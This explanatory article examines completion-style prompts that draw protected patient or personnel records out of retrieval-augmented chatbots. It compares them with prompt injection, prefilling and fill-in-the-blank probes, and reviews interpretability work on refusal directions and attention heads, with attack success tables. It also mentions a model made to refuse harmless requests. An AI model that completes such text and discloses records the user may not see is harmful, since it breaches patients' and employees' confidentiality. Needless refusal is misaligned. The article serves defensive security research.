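# Completion-style prompt attacks that extract protected data from retrieval-augmented chatbots

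## Retrieval-augmented chatbots and the protected records they can reach

A retrieval-augmented chatbot looks up documents relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the reply. Hospitals use such chatbots to search patient charts, and an employer can connect one to its personnel files. This design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), supplies information missing from the model's training data, which end at some date and do not include an organisation's private files. It also gives a program that answers any user access to those files. In a completion-style prompt attack, the user gives the chatbot the beginning of a text to continue instead of asking for a record, and the continuation may contain data that the model would have withheld if asked directly.

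Chatbots that work on patient records are already in routine clinical use. In September 2025, Stanford Medicine opened ChatEHR, a chat window inside its electronic health record, to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers. It had 23,000 sessions in the first three months (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, 2026). At Duke University's health system, 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks on a similar tool, Scout, covering the records of 37,002 patients (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, 2026). Patients can also be the users. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes MedEduChat, which retrieves a prostate cancer patient's own diagnosis, treatment history and clinical notes to explain them in lay terms. Fifteen patients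 took part in its usability study.

### One question through the pipeline

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) shows how a harmless request can reveal details of an individual patient. In its example, a staff member asks a hospital chatbot about the common side effects of radiation therapy.

Before anyone uses the chatbot, indexing software cleans the hospital's documents, splits them into passages called chunks, and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A database stores the embeddings for searching. The contents of this record store depend on the hospital. In *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots*, Guan, Kwok and colleagues (2025) found that health records (demographics, laboratory results, medication lists) and free-text clinical notes were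 among the most prominent sources, though many of the chatbots they reviewed draw only on guidelines and textbooks.

Under the defaults OpenAI documented, its file-search tool splits files into chunks of 800 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each chunk overlaps the next by 400 tokens, so most sentences appear in two chunks. The tool adds at most 20 chunks to the context, which is all the text the model is given when it writes. Twenty full chunks contain 16,000 tokens, or roughly 12,000 English words, though the answer may be only a paragraph long.

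When the question arrives, the software converts it into an embedding as well and measures how close it lies to each chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity, where $E(q)$ and $E(d)$ are the embeddings of the question and the chunk:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The retriever ranks the chunks by this score and keeps the top *k*. If *k* is 3, for example, it might keep a patient leaflet (0.84), a treatment protocol (0.81) and a follow-up note about a named patient who developed skin burns after radiotherapy (0.79). The score depends on the question and the chunk, not on who is asking. Unless separate software checks the user's permissions, the note enters the context because it is relevant.

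The system then combines the question and the retrieved passages into one augmented query, which Arzanipour and colleagues write as $q' = (q, D_q)$, and the language model produces a reply $y$ from it. The user sees only $y$ but chooses $q$, which influences which passages are retrieved and then appears in the context as a message to the model. For example, a user can bring oncology notes into the context by writing about oncology.

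Many deployed systems do not use a fixed top-*k* search. In ChatEHR, the clinician selects data sources and a time range for one patient, and the software loads that selection into the context, up to the patient's entire timeline. Scout also stays within a single chart but searches it in several steps. LLENS, an assistant at Hokkaido University Hospital, goes further and lists, searches and opens documents by itself, without embeddings. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito et al., 2026) reports a test of 180 questions about hospital documents. The same model answered 81.3% correctly when given the top ten chunks of one keyword search and 97.2% when free to search. The gain came from questions that required filtering or counting, where accuracy rose from 16.7% to 87.8%. The development team wrote the questions itself, and the documents were manuals,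 fee schedules and clinical guidelines. The team plans to connect patient records next. Results like these give hospitals a good reason to let the model search for itself, but doing so puts everything its tools can open within reach of an attack, rather than only *k* passages.

### How the model writes, and how it learns to decline

A language model generates text by predicting the next token. Given the context $x$, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, the model predicts again with that token added, and so on until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

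$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens written so far. Retrieval works because $x$ includes the retrieved passages. For example, a leaflet that lists fatigue and skin irritation makes those words more likely in the answer. The follow-up note also makes the words it contains more likely.

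Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. If asked a question, it may well reply with three more questions, since lists of questions are common in written text. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model further on examples of requests followed by good replies, until a helpful reply becomes the likely continuation of a request.

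For this to work, the model needs some sign of where a request ends and a reply should begin, which the chat template supplies. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from a company that hosts open models, explains how software turns a conversation into a single string of tokens, with special marker tokens that show which parts come from the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user and the assistant. The markers are conventions that each model learns in training. Two chat models built from the same base model can use different markers, and each performs much worse with the other's. Before the model writes, the template usually adds a last marker to open the assistant's turn. If a programmer leaves it out, the model may carry on with the user's message instead of answering it because, as the guide explains, a chat model still works by continuing a sequence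 of tokens.

The model receives the retrieved records in the same sequence of tokens as the system's instructions and the user's question, with markers separating them. ChatEHR's system prompt, for example, which Shah and colleagues print in full, instructs the model to rely on the patient notes "in previous messages". Training can teach a model to give the system's instructions more weight than the user's, but it cannot make the notes unreadable, because the model needs them to answer the question. The software also does not withhold any part of the context from a particular user during the calculation.

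Developers train refusals by much the same methods. They add training examples that pair requests the model should decline with replies that decline them. Many then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare alternative replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the raters prefer a polite refusal over a reply that discloses a stranger's medical history, the opening words of a refusal become more likely whenever a request resembles those in the training data. The model produces a refusal by predicting text, as it does any other reply. Nothing in this process checks the request against a list of permissions, and a request in an unfamiliar form may fail to trigger a refusal.

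Privacy refusals are harder to train into a model than other kinds because the right answer depends on the user. Training can teach a model not to help anyone build a bomb, but not which patients' charts a particular nurse may read, because the developer has never seen the hospital's records or staff list. The operator would have to supply those permissions in the system instructions and trust the model to apply them. ChatEHR's instructions instead deal with accuracy, such as staying within the notes and admitting when they do not contain an answer. The software restricts the model to one patient through the records it loads.

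### Protected from whom

Privacy law generally defines protected data by its content. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers identifiable health information held by healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. Its de-identification rules list eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and most dates connected with a person, such as admission dates. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader. It applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes most of a personnel file, and its Article 9 places health data in a special category with stricter conditions. According to Guan and colleagues, an attacker may still re-identify individuals from "de-identified" collections, so deleting the obvious identifiers does not guarantee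 privacy.

These categories show which records need care, but whether a given reply is a breach also depends on who is asking. The treating physician may see a laboratory result that a curious colleague may not. For a chatbot, protected data therefore has to mean information in the record store that the person asking is not entitled to see. If $D$ is everything in the store and $A(u)$ is the part that user $u$ may see, the data protected from $u$ is the remainder, $D \setminus A(u)$.

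A user may be allowed to see only part of a document. In a human-resources chatbot, a line manager might be allowed to see the dates of an employee's sick leave but not the diagnosis on the doctor's certificate, although both are in the same file and possibly the same chunk. The definition also covers more than personal data. In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) distinguish private information about a person from confidential information that parties have agreed to keep secret, such as a company's internal projects, but then treat the two together. An extraction attack does not depend on whether the information is private or confidential.

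### What the attacker can do

The attacker considered here is an ordinary user who can log in, send messages and read the replies. They may send many messages and adjust each one based on the last answer. They cannot inspect the model's parameters, browse the record store or edit the documents in it. They also cannot write the first words of the assistant's turn, a technique called prefilling that is available to developers who control the template. Arzanipour and colleagues classify this attacker as a black-box adversary, the kind with the least access. Their classification also separates attackers who know nothing of the documents from those who already know some of them. Hospital staff will often belong to the second group, since anyone who has written discharge letters knows what the hospital's letters look like.

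Few of the usual security measures address misuse by someone with a login. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot et al.) describes an assistant that runs entirely within a European hospital's secure network. This keeps patient data away from outside companies, but a user with a login already has access to the network. Duke logs every Scout task under one user and one patient record, which should deter misuse and lets Duke trace it afterwards, though by then the user has seen the reply.

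Indirect prompt injection is a different attack that is easily confused with this one. An outsider hides instructions in a document, such as an email or a web page, and waits for the victim's assistant to read it. The victim is the one using the chatbot and is usually entitled to the records it retrieves. The outsider does not see the reply, so the hidden instructions must also make the assistant send the data somewhere. Restricting each user to the records they may see does little against this attack, because the assistant acts with the victim's permissions, but it directly addresses the case of an ordinary user who asks for records they may not see. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false documents to distort the chatbot's answers, is also a separate attack because it requires write access to the record store, which an ordinary user lacks.

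Duke's security review of Scout, carried out between January and April 2026, offers early evidence that material already in a chatbot's context is easier to extract than records the session cannot reach. Testers tried to extract data across patients and failed, because other patients' charts were outside the session's reach. The system instructions were already in the context, and one tester found that an unusual substitution of characters drew out more of them than the developers intended. The developers fixed this flaw before the wider launch. This was only one review of one product, but tests of models without retrieval also suggest that models trained to protect private information can still disclose it under pressure. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with automated attackers that could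 change tactics from one message to the next. The attackers drew privacy violations in 86% of scenarios according to the abstract, and in more than 90% on average according to the results. They could use any of several strategies. The narrower question is what happens when another person's record is already in the context, only the model's refusal protects it, and the user's message does not look like a request for it.

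## What counts as a completion-style prompt

A completion-style prompt supplies an unfinished text whose natural continuation would contain protected data. Suppose someone with no right to see a patient's record sends the chatbot the letterhead, the patient's name and the first line of a discharge letter. The rest of such a letter normally gives the diagnosis, treatment and medication. If the model completes the letter from the patient's notes, it discloses all three, even though the sender never explicitly asked for them.

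A prompt counts as unfinished if the text as a whole is incomplete, even if its last sentence is complete. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026), which studies harmful requests to models without retrieval, uses a narrower definition in which prompts break off mid-sentence, with no full stop or question mark. That definition would exclude a discharge letter that ends after a complete first paragraph. The wider definition suits a record store better because letters, forms and clinic notes follow a familiar order, so a reader can tell what is missing even when the last sentence is complete.

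Whether a prompt meets the second condition depends on the store and the user. The natural continuation is what a competent writer would produce from the same retrieved passages. The opening of a leaflet on radiotherapy is also unfinished, but it fails the second condition because it continues with general advice that anyone may read. Neither condition depends on the model's response, so a prompt is still completion-style if the model refuses or invents the rest.

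### Steering retrieval and eliciting disclosure

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Good and The Bad* that to extract text from a record store, a single message has to make the retriever fetch the wanted record and make the model include that record in its answer. Older attacks did only half of this. Those aimed at memorised training data ignored the context, and those aimed at the system's instructions sought a fixed text that needs no retrieval. Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024), in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, set the same two goals for an attack that only finds out whether the store contains a given document.

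Zeng and colleagues gave each job its own part of the query:

$$q = \{\text{information}\} + \{\text{command}\}$$

The information part steers retrieval. For a store of company emails, it was the kind of phrase that usually comes just before a telephone number; for a store of medical dialogues, it was a question about a disease. The command part was an instruction to the model to repeat its context. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024) describes a similar prompt, with an "anchor query" for retrieval and an instruction to copy the text that precedes it.

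The opening of a record can lead the retriever to the full record and the model to reproduce it, without a command. The opening's embedding is close to those of similar records, particularly if it names the patient, so the retriever ranks them highly. The model then has the opening and the stored record in the same context, and can continue the opening by copying from the record. The way software splits documents makes this easier. With the 800-token chunks described earlier, a full first chunk that matches a 100-token opening also contains the next 700 tokens of the document.

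Commands can also interfere with retrieval. When Zeng and colleagues compared commands of different lengths, the longest one reduced the number of different documents retrieved, possibly because it took up so much of each query that the queries' embeddings became similar. Without a command, the queries retrieved a wider range of records, but the models reproduced little of them, so leaving out the command is not enough to extract much text. This result is weaker evidence about completion, because many of the study's probes were random web passages or plain requests for information about a disease rather than the opening of a stored text.

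The first description of completion-style extraction from RAG chatbots is hard to identify because the parts appeared separately. Zeng and colleagues used an opening phrase in their prompts but relied on a command. A few months later, *Generating Is Believing* (2024) introduced S²MIA. *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2024) describes S²MIA as prompting the chatbot with the first half of a document and comparing the reply with the second half. The attacker already has the whole document and wants to know only whether the store contains it. Someone who had only the first half could send the same prompt to try to extract the second.

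### Five techniques that resemble it

Several other techniques use unfinished text or have "completion" in their names, but they require different access and can reach different data.

| Technique | What the attacker supplies | Access it needs | Data it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion-style prompt | The beginning of a text | A login to the chatbot | Records in the store |
| Instruction-style prompt | An order to reveal or repeat the context | A login to the chatbot | Records in the store, or the system's instructions |
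| Fill-in-the-blank probe | A nearly complete text with gaps | A login, and most of the text | The missing words, or the fact that the store holds the document |
| Prefilling | The first words of the model's own reply | Control over the assistant's turn | Anything the model can write, including records in its context |
| Fake-completion injection | A pretended answer followed by a new instruction | A way to place text where the application will read it | Often none, as the usual aim is to redirect the application |
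| Prefix attack | The exact beginning of a training text | A way to query the model, and a copy of the training text | Text the model memorised in training |

**Instruction-style prompts** tell the model to disclose its context, whereas completion-style prompts tell it to write something, such as the rest of a letter. Both can contain instructions. A prompt that opens with a text fragment and then orders the model to repeat its context, as in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, is instruction-style. The two forms also rely on different abilities. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) re-tested earlier command-based attacks and found that their success depended heavily on how well the model followed instructions. Continuing a text relies on next-token prediction, which a model learns first.

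A **fill-in-the-blank probe** puts the gap inside the text instead of at the end. In *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) simulated a workplace assistant similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot, with an attacker who lacked clearance for a confidential report. They expected a direct request for the report's first sentence to fail, so the attacker supplied the sentence with one word blacked out and asked for help guessing it. The model would often supply a plausible word, and they found that an attacker could recover exact text in pieces this way. However, the attacker has to know nearly all of a sentence to gain one word of it, and the reply alone does not show whether that word came from the report or was a good guess. The deployment was hypothetical, so the study is evidence that these probes can work, but it does not show how often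 they work on a real product.

Liu and colleagues use blanks to test whether a store contains a document, a task known as membership inference. Their software divides the document into equal parts and masks one word in each, choosing words that are hard for a separate language model to predict. It avoids masking neighbouring words, because a model can then put answers in the wrong gaps, and checks for misspellings, which a model tends to correct. The attacker then sends the masked document to the chatbot. If the store contains the original, the retriever will probably fetch it, and the model can copy out the missing words. If the share of correct answers exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the store contains the document. In a test on medical dialogues, the chatbot restored about 90% of the masked words in stored documents and about 20% in others.

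The 90% shows how reliably a model can restore missing text once retrieval has supplied the original. It is not a rate of data extraction, because the attacker already knew all of those words. Membership can itself be sensitive. Learning that an addiction clinic's store contains a letter about someone, for example, reveals that the person is probably a patient there. Anderson and colleagues note that data owners can use the same test legitimately, to help prove that someone used their documents without permission.

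Membership tests need not involve unfinished text. Anderson and colleagues paste in the document and ask the chatbot whether it appears in the context, yes or no. A stronger version of their attack also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its answer, which an ordinary user cannot see. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) lists further variants, including questions that only someone with the document could answer. Guan and colleagues, reviewing healthcare chatbots, class both partial records offered for completion and masked text as membership inference, a classification based on the attacker's purpose. However, an attacker who has only part of a record may use it to try to extract the rest.

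In prefilling, the attacker writes the first $m$ tokens of the assistant's reply, $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and the model generates only from $y_{m+1}$ onwards. This prevents the model from opening with a refusal, which it can still do after a completion-style fragment because the fragment is only part of the context before the reply. A prefilled model may still change course later. A user can imitate prefilling by ending a message with a word of agreement, one of the nine kinds of cue that Kim and colleagues tested, but in an ordinary chatbot that word stays in the user's turn. Actual prefilling requires control of the template, which anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer has.

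Fake-completion injection is the attack most often confused with completion-style prompts, because both names use the word "completion". *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a "Completion" attack in which someone plants text in a document that an application will read. The planted text begins with a plausible answer to the user's task, so that the task appears finished, and then gives a new instruction. A more elaborate version adds several invented exchanges in between. The attack's name refers to the task that the attacker pretends is complete, whereas a completion-style prompt contains unfinished text.

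The attacker's position and aim also differ, as with the indirect injection described earlier. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which someone who can insert documents into a RAG store tries to make the chatbot give chosen answers to other people's questions. This attacker usually cannot read the legitimate documents in the store.

The shared name could mislead anyone choosing a defence. DataFilter, Wang and colleagues' proposed defence, removes injected instructions from retrieved documents and other outside data but trusts the prompt. It reduced the success rate of the injections they tested to about 2% on average. That result does not apply to completion-style prompts, which an attacker enters through the trusted prompt without needing a malicious document in the store.

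In a **prefix attack**, the attacker supplies the exact beginning of a text from the model's training data and checks whether the model produces the original ending. Zeng and colleagues remark that the need to know the training data limits the method's practical use, though it is a good way to measure memorisation. The prompt can look just like a completion-style one, and *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (2023) describes training-data extraction in general as a text completion task. However, a prefix attack targets text the model has memorised rather than documents it retrieves. If a hospital deletes a letter from its record store, or stops the retriever from fetching it, the chatbot can no longer copy it from there, but it may still reproduce any text the model has memorised. An auditor can often tell the two attacks apart by running the same prompt with retrieval switched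 off.

### Letters, forms and stories

A clinician might write half of a discharge letter and ask the hospital's chatbot to finish it from the patient's notes. She is treating the patient and is allowed to read every note involved. Her prompt has the same form as an attack, but the data are not protected from her, so the second condition fails and the prompt is an ordinary request for help with writing.

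Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024) made text continuation one of the four tasks in *CRUD-RAG*, their Chinese benchmark for RAG systems. They split news articles into a beginning and a continuation, then searched the web for each sentence of the continuation and put the related reports they found in the retrieval database. The system is given the beginning and has to write the rest. The benchmark's scores include BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts have in common. S²MIA also uses BLEU. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) explains that a large overlap between the reply and the target document suggests that the document is in the retrieval database. A system that is good at continuing texts from retrieved material will therefore tend to get high BLEU scores in both the benchmark and the attack.

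A colleague from another ward might paste in the same half-written letter out of curiosity. The two messages can be identical, and if the retriever does not check permissions, the retrieved context will be identical too. The replies will then differ only by random variation, so the text that saved the first clinician ten minutes shows her colleague a stranger's diagnosis. A third member of staff might paste the letter into the wrong window and receive the same text. That reply is still a leak even though the person is not attacking anything, because intent matters much less to the patient than it would in a disciplinary hearing.

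A form is harder to classify because a page with an employee's name at the top and empty fields below it is both an unfinished text and a text with blanks. If only the last field is empty, completion and fill-in-the-blank are the same thing. The label matters less than what information goes in the fields. If the line manager described earlier asks the chatbot to fill in an absence form with both the dates of sick leave and the diagnosis, the dates are legitimate but the diagnosis is a leak, even though both appear in the same reply to one prompt.

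Refusing prompts because of their format would not solve this problem. *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT, from its March version on, tended to hesitate when given a person's name followed by an empty field for an email address. That caution is sensible in a public chatbot, but in a personnel system it would stop human-resources officers from completing contact forms, as their job requires. It also might not block a request for the same information in the form of a letter.

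The opening of a short story can also be a completion-style prompt. Suppose a user writes one in which a real, named patient arrives at the clinic, and asks the chatbot to continue it. If the patient's record is not in the context, the natural continuation is fiction. It may be tasteless or defamatory, or even right by chance, but it does not come from the store. If the name causes the retriever to fetch the patient's notes, the natural continuation may include the real diagnosis, and the prompt is completion-style if the user does not have permission to read those notes. Calling the text fiction does not change what is in the model's context or who may see it. The user may not know whether the notes were retrieved.

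A user who is entitled to read a record may not be entitled to include it in a text that someone else will read. A clinician, for example, may see a patient's psychiatric history but should not put it in a letter to the patient's employer. *CI-Work* (2026) tests a related problem in offices, where an assistant searches a user's emails, documents and chats and then sends a message to someone else. The instructions press the assistant to include as much as possible, and the test checks whether it leaves out what the recipient should not receive. This differs from an extraction attack because the user already has access to the information. When a text will be passed on, the recipient's entitlement must be checked as well as the user's.

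Another reason to draw the line at entitlement is that security requirements are already stated in those terms. Balashov and colleagues set the goal that no prompt from a user without clearance should make a workplace assistant reveal anything from the private documents, except perhaps a harmless summary. This requirement covers every possible wording, so it does not depend on recognising an attack. In computer security, the underlying fault is called the confused deputy problem, in which someone induces a program with broader permissions than their own to act on their behalf. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, list confused-deputy cases separately from extraction attacks, citing Microsoft's Copilot exposing content from a confidential document that was supposed to have been deleted. A completion-style attack can belong to both categories, because an attacker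 can extract data by exploiting a confused deputy.

This can be written in the notation used earlier. If $R(q,D)$ is the set of passages that query $q$ brings into the context from store $D$, and $A(u)$ is what user $u$ may see, the passages at risk are

$$R(q,D)\setminus A(u)$$

If this set is empty, no wording of $q$ can draw protected records out of that context, but otherwise even an innocent request may do so. An auditor can't tell from a prompt's text whether the set is empty, and so can't separate attacks from ordinary work using logs of the prompts alone. The logs must also include which passages the software retrieved for each prompt and whether that user had permission to read them at the time.

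## Why a model may continue a text when it would refuse the question

If a passage that the user may not read is already in the context, only the model's tendency to refuse keeps it out of the reply. One explanation of why an unfinished text can get past that tendency rests on the order in which a model learns things:

1. Pretraining rewards the model for continuing any text coherently.
2. Developers add refusals later and train them mostly on messages that are recognisable as requests.
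3. An unfinished text may not look like any of those requests.
4. The tendency to continue can therefore outweigh the tendency to refuse.

Most of the evidence comes from testing models without retrieval on openly harmful requests, such as asking how to commit a crime. Applying it to patient or personnel records requires a further inference, which is weak in places.

### Continuation comes first and refusal later

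Pretraining teaches a model to continue the text it is given, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed how strong this tendency is. The researchers gave harmful instructions to two base models with no safety training. Llama-2-7B wrote harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When the researchers made each reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models continued the refusal too, so whether the tendency to continue text favours disclosure depends on the text that comes before.

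To find out when refusal develops, researchers have to look inside the model. For each token, every layer produces an activation, a long list of numbers that holds what the model has computed so far. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference $r$ is the refusal direction, and the second formula removes from an activation $x$ whatever part of it lies along $r$ (here $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one):

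$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x)$$

In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing this one direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With it added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of directions, with up to five dimensions, that control it. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) broke activations into smaller features and looked for those that cause refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal and found a distinct direction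 for each, although pushing activations along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Refusals on safety or policy grounds resembled one another more than they resembled replies about a missing ability or an unclear question. A refusal to open a colleague's chart may therefore differ internally from a refusal to explain a weapon, so results about weapons may not apply to charts.

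Researchers can also compare a model's refusal direction before and after its later training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, did this for OLMo-3, whose developer publishes checkpoints from every stage. The cosine between the refusal directions of the base and finished models was 0.155, against 0.070 for the upper end of a matched chance comparison. A cosine of 1 would mean that the base model already had the finished direction. The directions that encode moral content changed far less, with a cosine of about 0.76. In this model, refusal therefore comes mostly from later training, with a faint precursor in the base model. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its before-and-after comparison covers one model.

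Few developers publish the data they use to train refusals, but models' behaviour gives some indication of which requests it covers. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of personal information held in the memory of commercial AI agents, found that the agents refused 31.3% of requests about identifiers and 4.8% of those about preferences. That pattern fits training on obvious cases such as identity numbers, whereas much of the information in a personnel file or clinic note is less obviously sensitive.

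The best evidence on whether an unfinished text looks like a request to a model is indirect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) varied the instructions around multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer hazards. Llama-3.1-8B usually refused some of these questions when they were asked without answer options. For those questions, the probability that its reply to the multiple-choice version would open with a refusal was about 0.5, and adding an instruction to answer with a single letter cut it to about 0.05. The hazardous content stayed the same, and only the expected form of the answer changed. A half-written discharge letter also fixes the form of the answer, but the experiment did not test unfinished texts.

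### Heads that favour continuing and heads that favour refusing

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, tested the argument's conclusion most directly. They gave LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct harmful instructions followed by a short suffix that begins a compliant answer. The models typically refused when the suffix was inside the user's turn. Attacks succeeded much more often when the same suffix came after the marker that ends the user's turn, where the model's own reply begins, which is a form of prefilling.

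Deng and colleagues traced the difference to particular attention heads. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw on and adds information from them to the activations; LLaMA-2-7B has 1,024. Path patching measures how much each one matters. The researchers run the model on both versions of the prompt, then run it again with the output of a single head swapped in from the other version. If the probabilities for the next token shift, that head helps to produce the difference. They scored each head as

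$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{jailbreak}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}})$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. They read a high score as a sign that the swap brought the model back towards refusing. The formula fits that reading if the swap puts a "clean" output into the jailbreak run, but the paper's text describes the reverse, which would give the highest scores to heads with no effect. This leaves some doubt about how they selected the heads, though their next step tested the selected heads directly.

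They switched off each of the ten highest-scoring heads in turn by setting its output to zero. They called a head a safety head if attacks then succeeded more often, and a continuation head if attacks succeeded less often. The names describe a head's effect on this attack, and the model does not necessarily rely on a continuation head to finish an ordinary letter. They then multiplied the outputs of up to three heads of each kind by five. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat for three sets of harmful instructions.

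| Change to the model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| Three safety heads amplified | 4.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Three continuation heads amplified | 64.2 | 63.0 | 92.0 |
| Three safety heads off | 34.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| Three continuation heads off | 11.2 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| Three random heads off | 15.6 | 25.0 | 58.0 |

Amplifying a handful of heads can push the model strongly in either direction, although multiplying a head's output by five creates a state that the model would not reach in normal use. Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak arises primarily from competition between the two kinds of head, but the results from switching heads off support a weaker claim. With LLaMA-2's three continuation heads switched off, 11.2% of the AdvBench attacks still succeeded, compared with 16.0% before. Other heads may take over,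 or something else may contribute.

### Steering with the two kinds of head

Deng and colleagues turned the finding into a defence, Head Competition Steering. Before choosing each token, the software runs the model three times: unchanged, with the safety heads amplified, and with the continuation heads amplified. Each run gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software combines the scores as

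$$z_{\text{HCS}} = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}})$$

and picks the token with the highest result. Suppose a word that continues a harmful answer scores 6 in the unchanged run, 5 in the safety run and 7 in the continuation run, while a word that opens a refusal scores 5, 7 and 4. With $\alpha = 2$, the first word ends up with $6 + 2(5-7) = 2$ and the second with $5 + 2(7-4) = 11$, so the model refuses.

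The method takes a lot of compute because it needs three runs per token. To reduce this, the researchers also used distillation, training a copy of each model to imitate the steered one. The copy needs only one run per token. In the results below, lower is better for the two attack columns. Higher is better for MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

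| Model | JailbreakBench attacks | MaliciousInstruct attacks | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, unchanged | 26.0 | 58.0 | 47.1 | 31.6 |
| LLaMA-2, steered | 11.0 | 10.0 | 48.1 | 29.8 |
| LLaMA-2, distilled | 9.0 | 12.0 | 47.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5, unchanged | 36.0 | 68.0 | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5, steered | 9.0 | 7.0 | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 8.0 | 5.0 | 74.1 | 71.9 |

Steering with randomly chosen heads barely reduced attack success, so the choice of heads matters. Ordinary safety fine-tuning gave similar protection on LLaMA-2 but lowered its IFEval score by 5.3 points. On Qwen2.5, steering lowered the IFEval score by 10.9 points and distillation by only 0.6.

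These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Deng and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by comparing attack success on JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, the same sets on which they report the results. LLaMA-2's attack success rate on MaliciousInstruct ranged from 9% to 28% across the four values they tried. MMLU and IFEval do not test whether a steered model can still finish a legitimate discharge letter. A hospital would need to know this, because the method subtracts the continuation heads' influence from every token, including those a treating physician wants.

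The study has several limits. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The prompts asked for harmful instructions, not for private records in the model's context. Replies stopped at 32 tokens, about two dozen words, which might not be enough for a discharge letter to get past the patient's address. Most importantly, the successful attack put text in the assistant's turn, where an ordinary chatbot user cannot write. The models typically refused the version that such a user could send, but that version contained an openly harmful instruction, which a half-written letter does not.

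### Recognising a request and refusing it

A model that continues a record may have failed to detect that the record is sensitive, or it may have detected this and still not refused. These failures need different remedies. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that both occur. In three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. Activations at the last template token after the instruction clustered by whether the model would refuse. Harmful instructions that a model had accepted mostly still clustered with the harmful ones at the instruction's last token, so the model had detected the harm but did not refuse.

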